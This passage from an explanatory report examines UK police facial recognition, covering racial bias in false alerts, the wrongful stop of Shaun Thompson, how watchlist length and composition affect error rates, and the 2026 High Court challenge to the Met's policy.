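The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that police could use at settings with no significant demographic variation, and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine retrospective searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. In August 2026, the ICO was still urging forces to improve their data governance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

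The inspectorate published its findings that November. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises them in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Inspectors found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without doing enough checks. That undermines the police chiefs' assurance that human checks protect people from the bias.

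Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The figures may not cover exactly the same searches as the 2024 documents, but 74% is far above the 14% that forces got at the stricter threshold.

The inspectors also found that police did not always record their use of the software, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. Because the records were incomplete, the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that there were none.

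## Who is wrongly flagged and who is on the watchlists

### A man matched to his brother

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a black Londoner, near London Bridge station after the Met's facial recognition system wrongly matched him to his brother. The brother was wanted by a court for breaching bail in a case where he was accused of seriously assaulting Thompson himself. Thompson was on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep young people out of violence.

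Holgate and Farbey, the judges who heard Thompson's later legal challenge, said the officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after looking up his brother's police record, and a picture of his passport on his phone confirmed his identity. Big Brother Watch said in *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* that the stop lasted almost 30 minutes. In *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, from April 2026, it said "over 20 minutes" and added that officers had inspected him for scars and tattoos. The Met paid him a settlement.

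The officers' checks exposed the mistake, but Thompson still had to prove it despite their doubts. Under the Met's September 2024 policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or a detention. The policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person unless their own comparison of the pictures or the risks suggest otherwise, so a stop could still begin this way. A stop like his would not count against the force's record of no arrests from false alerts, because officers did not arrest him. His case may have been unusually bad. The Met said officers spoke to six people after false alerts in the year to September 2025, each for under five minutes.

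Thompson's case alone provides very little evidence for or against racial bias. The system confused him with a close relative, which could happen in a family of any ethnicity, and a single error can't show how often the system misidentifies people from different groups.

A stricter match threshold wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes either. Mansfield's 2023 study for the National Physical Laboratory included a pair of identical twins. Photographs of one twin scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against photographs of the other, well above the Met's current threshold of 0.64. A pair of non-identical twins scored no higher than strangers. The system never confused the identical twins in the live test, but both were on the watchlist, so each had a better match available. Thompson had no better match available, because his brother was on the police watchlist and he wasn't.

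### Eight false alerts out of ten

In its annual report for the year to September 2025, the Met counted ten people whom the system had wrongly flagged, eight of them black, BBC News reported. The force said the result was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant". Big Brother Watch found it disturbing that 80% of those wrongly flagged were black.

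Both arguments depend on how many of the three million faces scanned belonged to black people, but neither side gave that number. The table shows what the ten cases would mean under different assumptions.

| Assumed black share of people passing | Chance of at least eight black people out of ten, if errors fell evenly | Implied risk for black people, compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 in 2,400 | 12 times as high |
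| 40% | about 1 in 80 | 6 times as high |
| 50% | about 1 in 18 | 4 times as high |
| 80% | about 2 in 3 | equal |

By this calculation, the imbalance is statistically significant unless black people made up at least 44% of those passing the cameras. The threshold rises to 49% when testing only for errors that fall more heavily on black people. Nobody can check the Met's claim without an estimate of that share.

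The force is right that ten cases are too few to measure the size of any racial gap. Black people's long-run share of false alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The individual risk was also low. If a quarter of the people passing the cameras were black, they were wrongly flagged about once in every 94,000 passes.

Big Brother Watch's complaint about phone-based searches in South Wales also lacks a proper comparison. If black and Asian people are 7% of the population and almost a quarter of those scanned, officers scanned them at roughly four times the rate of everyone else. That is a large disparity, but to judge officers' choices, it would be better to compare the people scanned with everyone whom officers stopped and needed to identify, not with the whole population.

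The disparity also doesn't show that the software made more mistakes. But at the time of Mansfield's study, police ran phone searches without a threshold, so the software returned candidates even when the person wasn't in the database. The officer then had to notice that every candidate was wrong. If officers scan one group more often, more of its members risk being misidentified this way, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

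### Longer lists, more chances of a mistake

The Met's watchlists have grown quickly. Before the 2023 study, none had reached 10,000 images. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law, analysed the Met's 130 deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025. The watchlists ranged from 13,419 to 19,199 entries and averaged 15,537.

False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory estimated a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000 images, which implies about 1 in 3,800 for the average list of 15,537.

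By then the Met was using a threshold of 0.64 instead of 0.60. At a rate of 1 in 3,800, the 1.7 million faces it scanned in those eight months would have produced about 450 false alerts, but there were no more than 12. Longer watchlists do cause more errors, as Big Brother Watch argues, but their growth since 2022 has roughly doubled the risk at most, and the stricter threshold seems to have reduced it by a much larger factor.

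A longer list can also produce more correct alerts. If the extra people are as likely to walk past as those already listed, correct and false alerts rise together and the false share stays the same. That share rises when police add people who are unlikely to be nearby. In the 130 deployments, the system identified an average of 0.06% of the list, or about nine people out of 15,537, but the other entries could still produce false alerts.

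### How the make-up of a list changes the risk

Big Brother Watch also complains that police refuse to publish the ethnic make-up of their watchlists. The make-up matters for accuracy as well as trust, because someone is more likely to set off a false alert if the list contains many people who look like them.

Mansfield's estimates from still photographs show the effect. The laboratory counted how many wrong matches came from each group's images in its balanced database, then scaled each count to fit two imagined police lists. One had 10,000 images in the same proportions as the Met's arrests, and the other had 1,000 images and reflected arrests in South Wales.

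The table uses a threshold of 0.56, lower than the Met's, because wrong matches at higher thresholds are too rare to show the pattern. The middle column shows what would happen if the Met's list shrank to 1,000 images with the same composition.

| Person walking past | Met list, 10,000 images | Met list cut to 1,000 images | South Wales list, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 1 in 920 | about 1 in 9,200 | below 1 in 100,000 |
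| Black man | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| Asian man | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| White man | 1 in 5,800 | about 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

With the same software and threshold, black women face the highest risk of being wrongly flagged on the Met watchlist, and white men face the highest risk on the South Wales list. When the Met list is shortened to the same length as the South Wales list, a black man's risk is about eight times as high on the Met list as on the South Wales list, while a white man's is nearly twice as high on the South Wales list.

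The estimates for white men are based on very few wrong matches, so the exact figures are unreliable. But they show why a test on a balanced list can't establish whether a deployment is fair. They also suggest another possible reason why eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for black people. If black people are over-represented on its lists, they would receive more than their share of false alerts even if the software were equally good at telling people apart in every group. Existing disparities in arrests would then be contributing to the errors.

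Mansfield suggested that police forces might be able to test a particular watchlist for fairness before using it, by running the study's photographs against it. If forces published the results, or just the ethnic breakdown of each list, they would answer much of Big Brother Watch's complaint without identifying anyone.

### Who police may put on a list

The rules on who may be listed became clearer after a Court of Appeal ruling in 2020. Ed Bridges, whom police had neither listed nor stopped, had challenged South Wales Police's use of the cameras. The court found that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to list and where to put the cameras. The judges considered one category, "other persons where intelligence is required", too subjective. Big Brother Watch points out that the court also found breaches of equality and data protection law.

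The court rejected another of Bridges's arguments, holding that the effect on his own privacy was negligible and did not become more serious because the cameras had also scanned many other people. Police could therefore adopt the clearer rules the court required without shortening their watchlists.

The Met's current policy dates from September 2024. It ties each list to the purpose of the deployment.

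| Purpose | Who may be listed |
|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | Local suspects in the types of crime found there; suspects in serious crime; people whom the courts want; people under certain court orders; offenders under public protection supervision |
| Missing-person hotspot | Missing people whom the Met is looking for |
| Public event or critical infrastructure | Most of the hotspot categories, plus suspects who threaten public safety and people with convictions or cautions for certain terrorism, explosives or national security offences |
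| Intelligence that someone will be in a particular place | Suspects in serious crime; people whom the courts want; supervised offenders; missing or vulnerable people; some victims of serious crime |

Big Brother Watch credits its legal action with prompting the review that led to these rules. But Holgate and Farbey noted that the Met had decided on 14 March 2024 to hold the review, about three weeks after Thompson's stop and ten weeks before he and Silkie Carlo went to court. The group is only partly right that the new policy removed broad categories covering victims, people at "risk of harm" and the associates of listed people. Associates no longer have their own category, but police can still list vulnerable people and some victims when intelligence suggests where they will be.

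Big Brother Watch complains that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The rules allow this, because police may list someone to check that they are obeying a court order. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Supporters would call this useful supervision, while the group sees it as far from finding serious wanted criminals. A false-alert rate can't settle that disagreement, because the 27 who were not found in breach may all have been correct matches.

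Big Brother Watch also objects to police keeping custody photographs of people who were never convicted. Police add someone with a stored photograph to a live camera watchlist only if they have a reason to look for that person. In a retrospective search, though, anyone in the database could be wrongly matched.

Custody photographs also affect errors in live facial recognition. Mansfield noted that poor-quality pictures had tended to cause more false alerts in earlier deployments. Some people have several custody photographs, as the laboratory's 178,000 images came from only about 116,000 people. Guidance suggests that police consider listing several pictures of the same person. Each extra picture raises the chance of recognising the wanted person, but also of mistaking a passer-by for them.

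Facial recognition can match a face correctly and still flag someone wrongly if the police record is wrong. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes government plans to use live cameras for administrative immigration enforcement, which Big Brother Watch opposes. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in official records could lead to people being wrongly flagged. Accuracy tests would not detect these mistakes because the software would have recognised the right person.

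### What the High Court did not decide

Thompson and Carlo's case was heard in January 2026, and they lost in April. The settlement had already ended the part of the claim about Thompson's stop. They argued that the Met's new policy gave officers so much freedom over where to use the cameras that it did not count as proper law under the European Convention on Human Rights.

Their expert, Martin Utley, estimated that hotspots and the routes to them covered 85% of London. He later revised this to 62% by counting only roads and paths. The Met said the hotspots where police could place cameras covered 7.6% of London. The judges considered the size of the area irrelevant. In their view, the policy prevented arbitrary decisions by limiting purpose, people and places, and by requiring a check that each deployment was proportionate.

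Part of the judges' reasoning about watchlists is hard to reconcile with the accuracy evidence. The Met accepted that several categories of people on a hotspot list, including those wanted by the courts, need no connection with the area. The judges replied that adding such people intrudes no more on the rights of innocent passers-by. Passers-by are scanned however long the list is, but every added image raises the chance of a false alert. The judgment itself gives the laboratory's estimates of that chance as 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000 and 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000. At the Met's current error rate, the added images create a tiny extra risk for each person.

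The claimants also argued that the Met had used the same watchlist in different places. The judges agreed that lists of exactly the same size, with more than 10,000 names each, were hard to explain as coincidence, but they reached no conclusion because the claimants hadn't properly raised the issue in their claim. Two deployments on the same day could share a list without breaking the Met's rule that it must delete watchlists within 24 hours, but reusing one a week later would be harder to explain.

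The court heard even less about bias. The claimants' barrister argued that police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, which is a different complaint from the software making more mistakes with black faces. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could be unlawful, but found that the barrister had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk.

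Nobody showed the judges the text of the National Physical Laboratory's report, so they relied on a statement from Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's lead on facial recognition, that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by sex or race. Her statement is correct for thresholds of 0.60 and above, but not for the two lower thresholds at which the laboratory found a racial imbalance. The court had no reason to look further because the claimants challenged neither her description nor the laboratory's methods.

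They also chose not to argue that the policy was disproportionate, or that the Met had failed in its legal duty to consider equality. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) confirms that the concerns about ethnic minorities never became a separate legal challenge. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow framing of the case left significant questions unanswered. The Met can fairly say that its policy is lawful on the points the court considered, but it can't cite the judgment as a finding that the software is unbiased.

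The ruling also covers only the Met's policy, and other forces write their own. In August 2026, Big Brother Watch and seven other organisations asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned use of live cameras, according to *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live* (Collings, 2026).

After the judgment, Big Brother Watch said it supported Thompson's attempt to appeal and began raising money for the case. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that a court had granted permission or set a hearing date.
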